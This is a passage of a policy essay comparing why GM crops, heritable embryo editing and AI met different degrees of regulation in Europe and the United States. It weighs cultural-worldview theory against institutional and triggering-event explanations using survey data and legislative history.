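In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health. On this view, GM food should have divided Americans, because a few large companies sold patented seeds to farmers, a kind of business that egalitarians distrust. Party is only a rough substitute for worldview, but Kahan has also written repeatedly that Americans are not culturally polarised over GM food. In 2009, however, he and Rejeski had named genetically modified organisms,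 along with nuclear power, as a technology "whose development was stifled by political contention".

Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* suggests a possible reason. People form beliefs about risk partly to learn what scientists know and partly to express which group they belong to. Americans use their opinions on climate change for the second purpose, but evidently not their opinions on GM food. This is plausible, but it describes the outcome after the fact. Kahan accepts that a society's history determines which risks its members quarrel over, so no one could have used the theory in 1990 to predict that GM crops would cause a bigger fight in Europe than in the United States.

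In the surveys by Inbar and colleagues, 53 per cent of Americans wanted genetic engineering prohibited whatever its consequences, so the lenient American rules are hard to explain by saying that no group felt threatened. If both sides dislike a technology that much, the theory predicts strict rules, but Congress did not pass any.

Worldviews cannot explain much of the opposition in France either. In the same surveys, 85 per cent of French people wanted GM food prohibited. Suppose we divide the French into equal halves by any worldview. Even if everyone in one half wanted prohibition, that would supply only 50 of the 85 percentage points, so at least 70 per cent of the other half must have wanted it too. In Germany, where the total was 73 per cent, the same minimum is 46 per cent, just short of a majority.

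#### Embryos

The theory does better on embryo research, where the rules changed with the group in power, as it predicts. The issue divides Americans mainly along religious lines. Many conservative Christians regard destroying an embryo as killing a person, and they have had more influence in Republican governments than in Democratic ones. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, and he later vetoed two bills that would have loosened the limit. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

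By contrast, the spending condition that blocks heritable editing has survived since 2015 under both parties. The theory can explain this if the practice threatens both sides, and there is some reason to think it does. Religious conservatives object to how scientists treat embryos, while many egalitarians fear a revival of eugenics or rich parents buying advantages for their children. The two sides had already cooperated in Germany in 2002, when parliament debated importing embryonic stem cells and Christian Democrats and Greens jointly proposed a ban.

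This is the theory's most convincing application to biotechnology, although the naturalness view predicts the same ban. The theory also has to attribute the ban more to organised groups than to the public, since most Americans told Pew in 2018 that they would accept editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease.

### Worldviews and AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of the theory on AI. In April and May 2021, the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology students on an online master's programme at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in computing. They asked about AI in general and about six uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Before answering questions about each use, participants read one argument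 for it and one against.

The researchers measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's, and added risk aversion and techno-scepticism, a general distrust of new technology. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked regressions together. In outline, it assumes:

perceived benefit = demographics + values

support = demographics + values + perceived benefit

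Each term on the right has its own estimated weight. "Support" covers answers to three separate questions: whether people should use AI, whether someone should manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. The researchers had too few students to fit the full model to them, so its results describe the general public.

Individualists expected more benefit from AI, as they do from many technologies. Egalitarians also expected more benefit, although they are usually sceptical of technology, and they even tended to be more favourable to AI weapons. Techno-sceptics were less willing to support the use of AI.

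O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped computers would treat people more fairly than biased managers and officials do. They point out that AI developers were becoming more aware of bias in automated decisions at the time, so egalitarians might change their minds as they learned about this bias. The nanotechnology research suggests that people's views of AI depend heavily on which use they think of first.

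This reversal is the theory's best explanation of why AI met few rules. The people most likely to demand controls on a new industry saw AI as helpful, and individualists, who generally dislike government controls, also liked it. But the survey took place eighteen months before ChatGPT's release, when most people had little direct experience of AI.

#### Disliking AI and wanting it regulated

People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more likely to support its use, but perceived benefit had little effect on whether they wanted the government to regulate it. The full model explained 20.1 per cent of the variation in support for regulation, compared with 19.0 per cent without the effect of perceived benefit and 8.4 per cent without the direct effects of the four values.

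These results are evidence against the idea that people want strict rules for technologies that offer them nothing. They are weaker evidence for cultural theory, because two of the four values do not come from Kahan's scales. One statement used to measure techno-scepticism was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and agreeing with it is close to having an opinion about AI.

Older and more conservative Americans saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to support its use, but they were also less likely to want the government to regulate it. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more personal benefit from AI and wanted more regulation. The students were much keener on using AI than the public was, but both groups supported government regulation almost equally on average. People's opinions of a technology are evidently a poor predictor of whether they trust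 the government to control it, which weakens the theory's assumption that fear leads to law.

### Comparing whole countries

Other researchers have compared cultures across countries, which Kahan's scales cannot do. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on uncertainty avoidance, meaning how threatened their people feel by unfamiliar or ambiguous situations. If this trait produced precautionary law, people in high-scoring countries should want more regulation of AI.

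*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) tested this using answers collected from 7,855 people in ten European countries in November 2019. Of these, 58 per cent thought public policy was needed to make AI ethical, and 18 per cent thought the industry could deal with the problem itself. After adjusting for other differences, the study found no direct link between a country's uncertainty avoidance and its people's wish for government regulation. People in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were more likely to trust the industry.

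There was an indirect link. People in high-scoring countries worried more that nobody would be responsible for accidents or that they would have nobody to complain to, and people with either worry were more likely to want government regulation. But the whole model explained little of the variation in what people wanted.

The design was also weak for comparing cultures. The study adjusted for each country's media system, which grouped the ten countries into five pairs. Its estimate therefore depends on differences within pairs, such as the one between the Czech Republic and Poland, and hardly at all on the much larger difference between Denmark (a score of 23) and Poland (93).

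Uncertainty avoidance does not fit the history of GM crops well either. France and Italy, which score high on Hofstede's index, joined the block on new approvals in 1999, but so did Denmark, which has the lowest score of the ten. Spain and Portugal also score high, yet they are the only EU countries that grow GM crops.

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) looked at political systems instead, combining a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries with ratings of how democratic each country is. People in more democratic countries accepted AI less. With income, education and knowledge of AI held constant, a country rated five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point acceptance scale. The pattern remained with democracy ratings from 2017, before the AI boom, so recent effects of AI on politics are unlikely to explain it.

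The study covers only 47 countries in a single period, so it cannot show that democracy causes scepticism, and it did not examine support for regulation. Greater public acceptance of AI does not always bring lighter regulation. China has a low democracy rating and its people are unusually positive about AI, yet it required companies to register chatbots before launch, while the United States did not.

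### Has AI become a partisan issue?

American opinion on AI had not split along the usual party lines by 2025. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in earlier Pew surveys, but in 2025 the two were about equally worried, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. Senators of both parties rejected the ban on state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each.

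The parties did disagree about who could be trusted to control AI. In Pew's 2025 research, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Kahan's theory would predict the opposite, because individualists are supposed to distrust government regulation and are more common among Republicans. Many people were probably judging the president, who was a Republican.

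## The view that institutions, interests and triggering events decided it

In a January 1999 *Time* poll, 81 per cent of Americans said that labelling of GM food should be mandatory (Vogel 2001, *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*). Congress did not pass a national labelling law until 2016. In Europe, five governments announced five months after the poll that they would block new GM crops.

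On this view, people feel uneasy about most powerful new technologies, including GM food and AI, and politics determines whether that unease becomes law. Unease can last for decades without much effect. It becomes law when a triggering event quickly turns it into political pressure, organised groups know how to use that pressure, and the decision-making rules give those groups something they can block. The event need not be logically connected to the technology.

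### How Europe turned against GM crops

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably through exposure to BSE. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and the European Commission, which had accepted their assurances, now banned its export. According to Lofstedt (2018), the prime minister, John Major, considered it the worst crisis since Suez in 1956. People could easily apply the lesson of BSE to genetic engineering, though the two were unrelated. Experts had vouched for an industrial method of producing food and been wrong, and shoppers had run the risk for no benefit they could see.

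American ships brought the first GM soya to Europe at the end of that year. Only about 2 per cent of the American harvest was genetically modified, but farmers and traders had mixed it with the rest. More than half of all processed foods contained soya, so shoppers couldn't avoid the GM beans. Monsanto, the American company that had developed them, chose not to label them. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes unless the seller could guarantee it was free of GM beans.

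In December the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize from a Swiss company, although only the French government voted for it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize at home within weeks, using Article 16 of the 1990 directive. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how quickly the coverage changed. One British newspaper celebrated a world first in its headline, but within a day newspapers were writing of "Hitler's dream", and within three days of eugenics and designer babies.

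Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth identified governments that already had doubts about GM foods, such as those of Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and put their officials in touch with critical scientists. The officials then used the approval procedure to object to applications or ask for more data, which slowed every approval. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) quotes an activist who found the companies' applications "really quite sketchy" and easy to criticise.

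Monsanto tried to win people over with a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44 per cent before the campaign to 51 per cent after it. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. His institute suspended him, and in February 1999 British newspapers took up his case and campaigned against "Frankenstein foods".

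#### The supermarkets

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own brands. Almost every large European supermarket chain and food manufacturer had followed by the spring of 1999. According to Gaskell, Iceland's British rivals followed mainly to stay competitive. But people in his group interviews took the withdrawals as proof that the food had been unsafe.

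According to Mohorčich, the shops had so much power because a few large chains dominated European food retailing after two decades of mergers, and the seed companies could not reach shoppers without them. The chains competed fiercely over quality and could easily buy ordinary soya elsewhere. Once the chains refused GM ingredients, food manufacturers stopped buying them, and even farmers outside Europe hesitated to plant the seed.

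Refusing GM ingredients also cost the shops very little. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, cites an estimate that if farmers everywhere adopted GM maize and soya, maize would become at most 4.9 per cent cheaper and soya 1.7 per cent. American buyers had similar power when they chose to use it. Restaurant chains that feared a campaign against their chips told farmers they did not want GM potatoes. Farmers stopped growing them, even though American regulators had approved the crop.

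#### Five governments and thirty votes

France's conservative government had been one of the strongest supporters of GM crops in Europe. In June 1997 a left-wing coalition replaced it, bringing the Greens into government for the first time, with Dominique Voynet as environment minister. She refused to sign the final consent for two GM products already approved at European level. By 1999 France was asking for a suspension of all new authorisations.

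An approval needed 62 of the 87 weighted votes in the EU's Council, so 26 votes could block it. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece had five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two. When these five governments announced their position in June 1999, their 30 votes were enough to block any application without help from the other ten members.

The Commission could still have approved crops by itself, as it had approved the Swiss maize, but it was a bad time to overrule five governments. The maize approval had provoked two national bans and a protest from the European Parliament. The commissioners had also resigned together in March 1999 over a report on fraud and mismanagement, and were staying on only until their successors took over.

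### What the polls measured

The Eurobarometer surveys of 1996 and 1999 are the usual evidence that Europeans turned against GM food. The table gives the percentage opposed, calculated from the support figures in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 46 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Greece | 51 | 81 | 76 | 88 |
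| Britain | 33 | 53 | 37 | 52 |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | 53 | 75 |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

The original survey's figure for Britain in 1999 is 53 per cent. Some accounts give 51 per cent, including Mohorčich, who uses 51 in the text but 53 in a table.

These are percentages of what Gaskell calls the "decided public", which was only about half of the people surveyed. To count as opponents, people had to say that GM food was useless, risky and morally unacceptable, and that nobody should encourage it. Supporters found it useful and acceptable and wanted to encourage it, whether or not they thought it risky. Gaskell left out everyone who gave another combination of answers or didn't answer a question.

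Counting only the decided public makes the rise in opposition to GM food look larger than it was. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39 to 53 per cent of the decided public between 1996 and 1999, but only from 20 to 24 per cent of all respondents. Support fell much further, from 32 to 21 per cent of all respondents. The decided public therefore shrank from 52 to 45 per cent of the sample, which raised the opponents' share of it.

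The dates of the surveys also matter. The first took place in autumn 1996, after the BSE announcement, so the rise in opposition between the two does not include any immediate effect of BSE. According to Allum, Bauer and colleagues in *Biotechnology and the European public*, the second took place in November 1999, five months after the governments announced their block, so some people may have turned against GM food because their government had.

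Europeans were also becoming less optimistic about biotechnology before any of these events. Gaskell and colleagues calculate an index of optimism by taking the percentage of people who expect a technology to improve life, subtracting the percentage who expect it to make life worse, and dividing by the percentage who gave any opinion. In Britain the index for biotechnology fell from 53 in 1991 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, so more than half of the fall came before GM soya had reached the shops. The events seem to have sped up a decline that had already begun.

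Public opinion is a poor predictor of which governments acted. Austrians were the most hostile to GM food in 1996, but Austria was not one of the five governments in the block. British opposition rose by 20 points, and Tony Blair's government became more cautious but did not join either. By 2002 most of the British change had reversed, while the EU was drafting stricter labelling rules. The institutional view can explain this, because a rule stays in force until someone has the votes to repeal it.

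### Vogel, Bernauer and Jasanoff on the causes

Vogel argues that Europe became stricter than the United States around 1990, and attributes the change largely to failures by regulators, the worst of which was over BSE. In France, officials had let haemophiliacs receive blood contaminated with HIV, and former ministers faced criminal charges. The French government had also been slow to ban asbestos. Politicians who remember colleagues in court have a strong reason to risk an unnecessary ban rather than approve something that could kill people.

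Vogel adds two other causes. Environmental and consumer groups, once influential mainly in Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, gained influence in Britain and France. The EU's single market also made people rely on regulators in fifteen countries, including some they had no reason to trust. In a later summary of his argument, Vogel gives more weight to politicians' preferences. Republicans in the United States turned against new regulation after 1990, while many conservatives in Europe kept supporting it.

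The evidence on trust only partly fits this explanation. Vogel cites polls in which 90 per cent of Americans believed what their Department of Agriculture said about biotechnology and 12 per cent of Europeans trusted their national regulators. But Lofstedt reports that British trust in policymakers fell from 39 to 22 per cent between 1974 and 1996, so the decline probably came largely before the BSE announcement. American regulators also had failures, including one in 2000, when a GM maize they had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but no moratorium followed. Beinisch (2012), reviewing Vogel's book in *Book Review*, found that its causes organised the story better than they explained it.

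Bernauer, a political scientist in Zurich, puts more emphasis on which groups could organise. In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, he attributes the divergence to public opinion, interest groups and institutions. With Erika Meins, he applied the argument to Europe in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, which found that public outrage made it easier for campaign groups to act collectively and that the EU's several levels of decision-making helped them. American producers were better organised than their critics, and their industry was much larger than Europe's. Just Food reports estimates that American biotechnology companies had revenue of $18.6 billion in 1996–97, six times the revenue of EU companies.

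Bernauer's other argument concerns what happens when a few countries in a common market want stricter rules than the rest:

1. A strict country bans a product that the EU has approved.
2. The Commission could try to force that country to open its market, but this is slow and unpopular.
3. While the ban lasts, companies face different rules in different countries, which is what the single market was meant to prevent.
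4. The easiest way to restore a common rule is to tighten it until the strict country accepts it.

The common standard therefore moves towards that of the most cautious members, which Legal Anthology's *Genes, Trade and Regulation* calls "ratcheting up". American states could do much less to raise the standard for GM crops, because they had little power to keep out a crop that federal agencies had cleared.

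Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, doubts that any single story explains the differences. In *Trading Uncertainties* (2008), she points out that Britain was strict in practice on GM crops but permissive on embryo research, whereas the United States was relaxed about GM crops but fought for years over stem cells. Germany was cautious about both.

Jasanoff attributes these patterns to national political cultures, meaning settled expectations about who should bear the risks of innovation, which experts to trust, and how a government should justify what it claims to know. She calls the last of these a nation's "civic epistemology". American officials saw biotechnology as a series of products and left much of the risk to companies and buyers. British officials saw it as a process that needed watching, partly because a state with a National Health Service has to care for people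 injured by an innovation. Germans also worried that science, industry and the state might together abuse their power, as they had before.

#### Where they disagree

The main disagreement is about how much lasting cultural differences can explain. If Americans were stricter than Europeans in the 1970s and more lenient in the 1990s, a fixed difference in attitudes to risk cannot explain the change, as AICGS (2013) also argues. Vogel doubts that Europeans care more about natural food, since the British ate plenty of processed food and still rejected GM ingredients. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, found that controversies broke out in several EU countries at almost the same time and with similar arguments. Shared events explain this more easily than separate national traditions do.

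Jasanoff counters persuasively that British officials already favoured caution before most people had heard of BSE, and that Europe wrote its GMO law in 1990. Public attitudes also differed before the turn. In a 1995 survey that Vogel cites, 21 per cent of Americans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 57 per cent of Germans and 85 per cent of Swedes. For reasons like these, Stephan argues in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* for adding culture to the political explanations.

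Vogel and Bernauer also differ over economic interests. Vogel rejects the common suspicion that Europe was protecting its farmers. The main French farmers' union supported GM maize, European livestock farmers wanted cheap feed, and European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca lost sales along with Monsanto. This objection does not apply to Bernauer's account, which does not depend on protectionism. Producers in Europe were divided, and the supermarkets, which dealt directly with customers, sided with the campaigners.

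The 1990 directive is hard for Vogel and Bernauer to explain because hardly anyone in the public was demanding it. Officials settled the matter among themselves. In Brussels, the Commission's environment department took charge of the draft and insisted on regulating the technique, over the research department's objections. In Washington, the Environmental Protection Agency also wanted special procedures, but the White House took control and preferred to rely on existing laws. The European law might have been different if another department had been in charge of the draft.

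The accounts are therefore more compatible than their disagreements suggest. Officials introduced an approval requirement in 1990, the events of 1996 to 1999 led several governments to withhold approval, and the voting rules kept the refusals in place. Culture may have influenced all three steps, but it cannot explain why approvals stopped in 1998 rather than 1992.

### Why governments banned embryo editing so early

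No scandal of this kind preceded the bans on heritable editing. Germany passed its law in 1990 and the Oviedo Convention opened for signature in 1997, when nobody could edit an embryo reliably. The bans therefore closed no clinics and took no treatment away from patients. Negotiators in Germany and at the Council of Europe could agree on a principle without weighing it against the needs of a particular sick child.

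The announcement of Dolly added some urgency. Within a year, the Council of Europe had opened a further treaty against cloning human beings. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a declaration on the human genome that identified germline interventions as possibly contrary to human dignity.

The memory of eugenics was strongest in Germany, where the Nazis had forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people. Jasanoff describes a state that avoids difficult cases by drawing firm legal lines, because officials fear that allowing one exception would lead to a *Dammbruch*, or bursting of the dam. German law therefore forbids scientists even to create spare embryos. The memory of eugenics explains Germany's criminal penalties better than it explains the breadth of the bans elsewhere. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, but Congress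 has never passed a statute against heritable editing.

Abortion politics is more important in the American case. Voters and politicians who cared about embryos were already well organised, and the yearly budget let them act through Congress without a separate debate. They objected mainly to destroying embryos. Editing an embryo so that it can be born does not destroy it, but researchers cannot develop the technique without discarding many others.

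In Britain the opponents of embryo research lost. In 1985 Members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop it, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and infertile couples then campaigned for the research, supported by the report of a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Jasanoff credits Warnock with bringing a divided committee to a workable compromise, which became the basis of the 1990 law. That law allowed experiments on early embryos but banned treatment that altered an embryo's genes. McManigal (2013) likewise argues that institutions explain the differences between British and American policy on GM crops and stem cells.

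Heritable editing had few campaigners because few people stood to gain from it. Most couples who risk passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead, so the market was small. A 1998 EU directive made it smaller still by ruling out patents on methods of changing the human germline. A treatment with organised supporters can win approval. British researchers, charities and affected families lobbied together for mitochondrial donation, and the House of Commons approved it in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128.

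This account explains why the bans met so little resistance. Many people dislike technologies that governments never prohibit, but a ban is much easier to pass when it costs nobody any money. The account also suggests that the bans will face more pressure as companies such as Preventive and Origin Genomics gain investors and possible customers.

### What was different about AI

Most of the conditions that helped campaigners against GM crops were missing for AI, but some of these differences are less decisive than they look.

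**Industry.** American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or $23 million a year. Digital companies were spending about €97 million a year to lobby in Europe alone by 2021, and €151 million by 2025, though these figures cover all their business, not only AI. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million to support American political candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

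Companies did get results from lobbying. OpenAI urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and the final AI Act did not classify them that way. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying these systems, at a time when the French company Mistral hoped to compete with American companies. France had led the effort to block GM crops in 1999, although it had a large seed industry.

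However, wealthy industries do not always get their way. Monsanto and its European rivals were rich too, but they still faced precautionary regulation, and the US Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that much of the technology industry wanted. AI companies are also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards, so the industry's political spending is no longer all directed against politicians who favour rules.

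**Rivalry with China.** European leaders worried that restricting GM crops would harm their economies, and Blair often said so, but none thought it would make them lose a war. Many American officials think that falling behind China in AI might do so. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Anyone who proposes a long approval process therefore has to answer the objection that China would use the time to catch up.

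Rivalry can also lead to stricter control. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026, citing national security, and a government that sees AI as a weapon has a reason to decide who may have it. China competes just as hard and still checks chatbots before their public launch. Rivalry therefore better explains why governments avoided delay than why they avoided rules.

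**Consumers and shops.** People use chatbots directly through a website or an app, without a supermarket in between. Apple and Google could remove an app from their stores, but people could still use the website, and Google sells its own AI model. No small rival can gain by advertising an AI-free version, as the supermarket chain Iceland did with food free of genetically modified ingredients, because for most users the AI is the product. Hospitals, schools and employers can refuse to buy AI, but each would have to decide separately, and their staff may use it anyway.

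Italy came closest to a national ban. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400 per cent, whereas hardly any Austrians had wanted to buy the Swiss maize when Austria banned it. Other governments opened inquiries but did not impose bans, and OpenAI restored the service in Italy after changing its privacy notices and controls.

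**Allies in government.** The Greens had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s, and by 1999 they held ministries in several countries. No governing party in Europe or the United States has made controlling AI one of its main priorities. Politicians who want strict rules, such as Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders, come from different parties and have different aims. The European Commission's environment department drafted the law on GMOs, whereas the department that drafted the AI Act was also responsible for promoting Europe's digital industry.

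**The power to block.** A GM crop stayed off the European market unless enough governments voted for it or the Commission was willing to act alone, whereas an AI model can go on sale unless someone stops it. Opponents of GM crops therefore needed only a minority, but restricting AI by law takes a majority, and in the US Senate usually 60 votes out of 100. If 35 per cent of legislators opposed a technology and the rest supported it, the opponents could have blocked every new product under the European GMO rules, unless the Commission acted alone, but none under the American rules for AI.

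This is probably the most important difference, and it does not depend on people fearing GM crops more than AI. But it does not explain why Europeans created the approval requirement in 1990, before a large industry had customers to defend.

### GM protest as a model for pausing AI

In 2023, when the first groups began to demonstrate for a pause in AI development, some of their supporters were encouraged by the European campaign against GM crops, in which a few activists had defeated powerful companies without a disaster to prove them right. The GM protests were small and theatrical. Some activists tore up experimental fields, which helped to reduce European field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. AI protesters have fewer physical targets, although local residents have begun to oppose data centres.

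The argument for optimism was that the public already worried about AI and that a pause, like Europe's moratorium, could leave existing products in use. The argument for pessimism was that the AI protesters had hardly any allies in power and that nobody could say when a triggering event might come. Several of the judgements behind this comparison no longer hold:

- **Lobbying.** In 2023 it was possible to argue that AI companies were lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s. The election funds of 2025 and 2026 have made that untenable.
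- **Allies.** It was then unclear whether any national politician supported a pause. Sanders has since proposed one, though without the votes to pass it.
- **American law.** The federal government had only voluntary frameworks for AI. Since June 2026 it has held back or withdrawn three models, and California has a law on frontier developers.
- **Pressure from customers.** OpenAI was losing money and did not seem to depend on customers in the short term, so a boycott looked pointless. It now sells subscriptions to a very large public and has more to lose from one.

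The judgement about decentralisation has held up better. National governments could tighten the rules on GM crops one by one, and each ban put pressure on the rest. The AI Act sets common rules for general-purpose models and leaves national governments little room for stricter ones, so a European country would struggle to start the same process. American states have more freedom for now. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws in turn, and companies have asked for a single rule, much as they did in Europe in the 1990s. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier AI, whereas the EU avoided conflict among its members by tightening its common standard.

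Supporters of a pause also distinguished triggering events from warning shots, which are incidents that demonstrate the danger itself. Dolly and BSE were triggering events, since neither showed that GM food was harmful. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was closer to a warning shot, because it showed what the model could do to other people's software. It led to an executive order within eight weeks, but it did so by alarming security officials, who could act without the support of a protest movement, supermarkets or a majority in Congress.

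## Does public demand for regulation become law?

Comparing polls with statutes can test the psychological explanations for regulation against the political one. If fear or moral objection drives regulation, governments should be strictest where most people want them to be. A large majority can want stricter rules for years without getting them if institutions and events drive regulation.

### Opinion and law in five cases

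| | Public opinion | Law | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food in Europe | 62% of Italians call it unsafe, and most French and German people want it prohibited | Every product needs approval, and most need a label | Yes |
| GM food in the United States | 38% call it unsafe and 27% call it safe | The food needs no approval | No |
| Embryo editing | Most people accept it to treat serious disease, but few accept it to raise intelligence | Most countries with a policy prohibit it for any purpose | Only on enhancement |
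| AI in the United States | Between 66% and 76% want more regulation | No statute requires approval, though officials have held up models since June 2026 | Mostly not |
| AI in Europe | 84% want careful management of AI at work | Developers have duties and the law bans some uses, but models need no approval | Partly |

Pew Research Center polled people in 20 countries about the safety of GM food between October 2019 and March 2020. Across those countries, a median of 48 per cent thought GM food unsafe to eat, 13 per cent thought it safe, and 37 per cent said they did not know enough.

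Differences between countries give the psychological explanations some support. Russians were the most suspicious, with 70 per cent calling GM food unsafe, and Russia banned the cultivation of GM crops in 2016. Australians were evenly split, at 31 per cent each way, and Australian farmers grow GM canola and cotton. But more Americans thought the food unsafe than safe, and American rules are among the most permissive in the world. Inbar and colleagues found that a majority of Americans favoured prohibition, so a lack of majority opposition does not seem to explain the permissive rules.

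Pew's survey also took place almost thirty years after Europe adopted its first GMO law. A shopper who learns that a food needs special approval and a label may conclude that it is risky, so European law may have caused some of the public opinion that now matches it.

#### When voters decide directly

Switzerland and California have let voters decide directly on GM rules. In 1998 two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban transgenic animals and the release of GM organisms. In November 2005, 55.7 per cent approved a narrower proposal, a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, which parliament has repeatedly extended.

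A September 2012 poll found 61 per cent of California voters in favour of Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food. Food and seed companies spent about $45 million campaigning against it, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and warned that it would raise grocery prices. In November, 51.4 per cent voted no. Most Californians probably did like the idea of a label, but many stopped supporting it after hearing that it would make food more expensive.

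### What people think of the embryo ban

People are most willing to accept embryo editing when asked about treating or preventing serious disease. Across the 20 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 70 per cent said it was appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 14 per cent said the same about making the baby more intelligent. Americans had given similar answers in 2018, and an Associated Press-NORC poll that December, weeks after He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins, also found about seven in ten in favour of editing to prevent an incurable or fatal disease. In Britain, 53 per cent supported editing to prevent severe conditions such as cystic fibrosis in a 2022 poll for a charity, the Progress Educational Trust.

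The bans look more popular in the answers to other questions. A median of 63 per cent in the same 20 countries called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. In a country where both medians applied, at least 33 per cent of people (70 + 63 − 100) would have approved of the treatment but objected to the research needed to develop it. Editing babies' genes does require testing on embryos, and in Pew's 2018 survey 65 per cent of Americans said that it would take medical technology too far in that case.

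In November 2021, Pew asked 10,260 Americans whether widespread gene editing to reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society. Thirty per cent said good, 30 per cent said bad and 39 per cent were not sure.

The bans are therefore stricter than most people's stated objections, but that does not mean the public wants them repealed. Few people would benefit from the treatment, so politicians lose few votes by leaving the bans in place.

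### What Americans said about AI in 2026

Several American polls covered AI regulation between June and October 2026. The fairest wording is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where respondents could say the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a University of Southern California survey in which a larger sample was asked whether the government was doing too little. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026) gives detailed results from a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports one by Harris for a Harvard research centre.

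| Poll | When and whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July, 1,320 adults | 68% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount, 8% too much (Democrats 80% too little, Republicans 58%) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October, registered voters | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans want stricter regulation |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Published 2 October, voters | 74% want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI |
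| Navigator Research | Early October, Americans nationwide | 66% want more regulation, 12% want less (Democrats 74% more, Republicans 61%) |
| USC | October, 2,980 adults | 76% say the government is doing too little (Democrats 86%, Republicans 68%) |

People who use AI a great deal also want rules. In the USC survey, 73 per cent of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76 per cent of people who never used AI. In the Annenberg survey, the figures were 63 per cent for heavy users and 71 per cent for non-users, a gap that could be due to chance. Even among people who told Navigator that they love AI, 57 per cent wanted more regulation. The small differences between users and non-users suggest that familiarity with AI has not made Americans content with light rules.

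#### More regulation, but by whom?

People can want more regulation without wanting pre-market authorisation. The poll question closest to pre-market authorisation is in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), where a vast majority favoured requiring companies' models to meet independent safety benchmarks.

The agreement weakens when pollsters ask who should be in charge. Navigator let people choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Forty-eight per cent chose independent experts, 33 per cent a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21 per cent the AI companies themselves. The Harris poll found 74 per cent in favour of a government agency, so support for an agency depends heavily on whether people are offered alternatives. In December 2025, Fox News found voters split almost evenly between oversight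 by the industry (28 per cent), the states (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent). A month later, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

Legislators vote on specific bills. A bill has to give somebody the power to regulate, and each choice loses the support of some people who favored more regulation in general.

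### Similar demand and different laws

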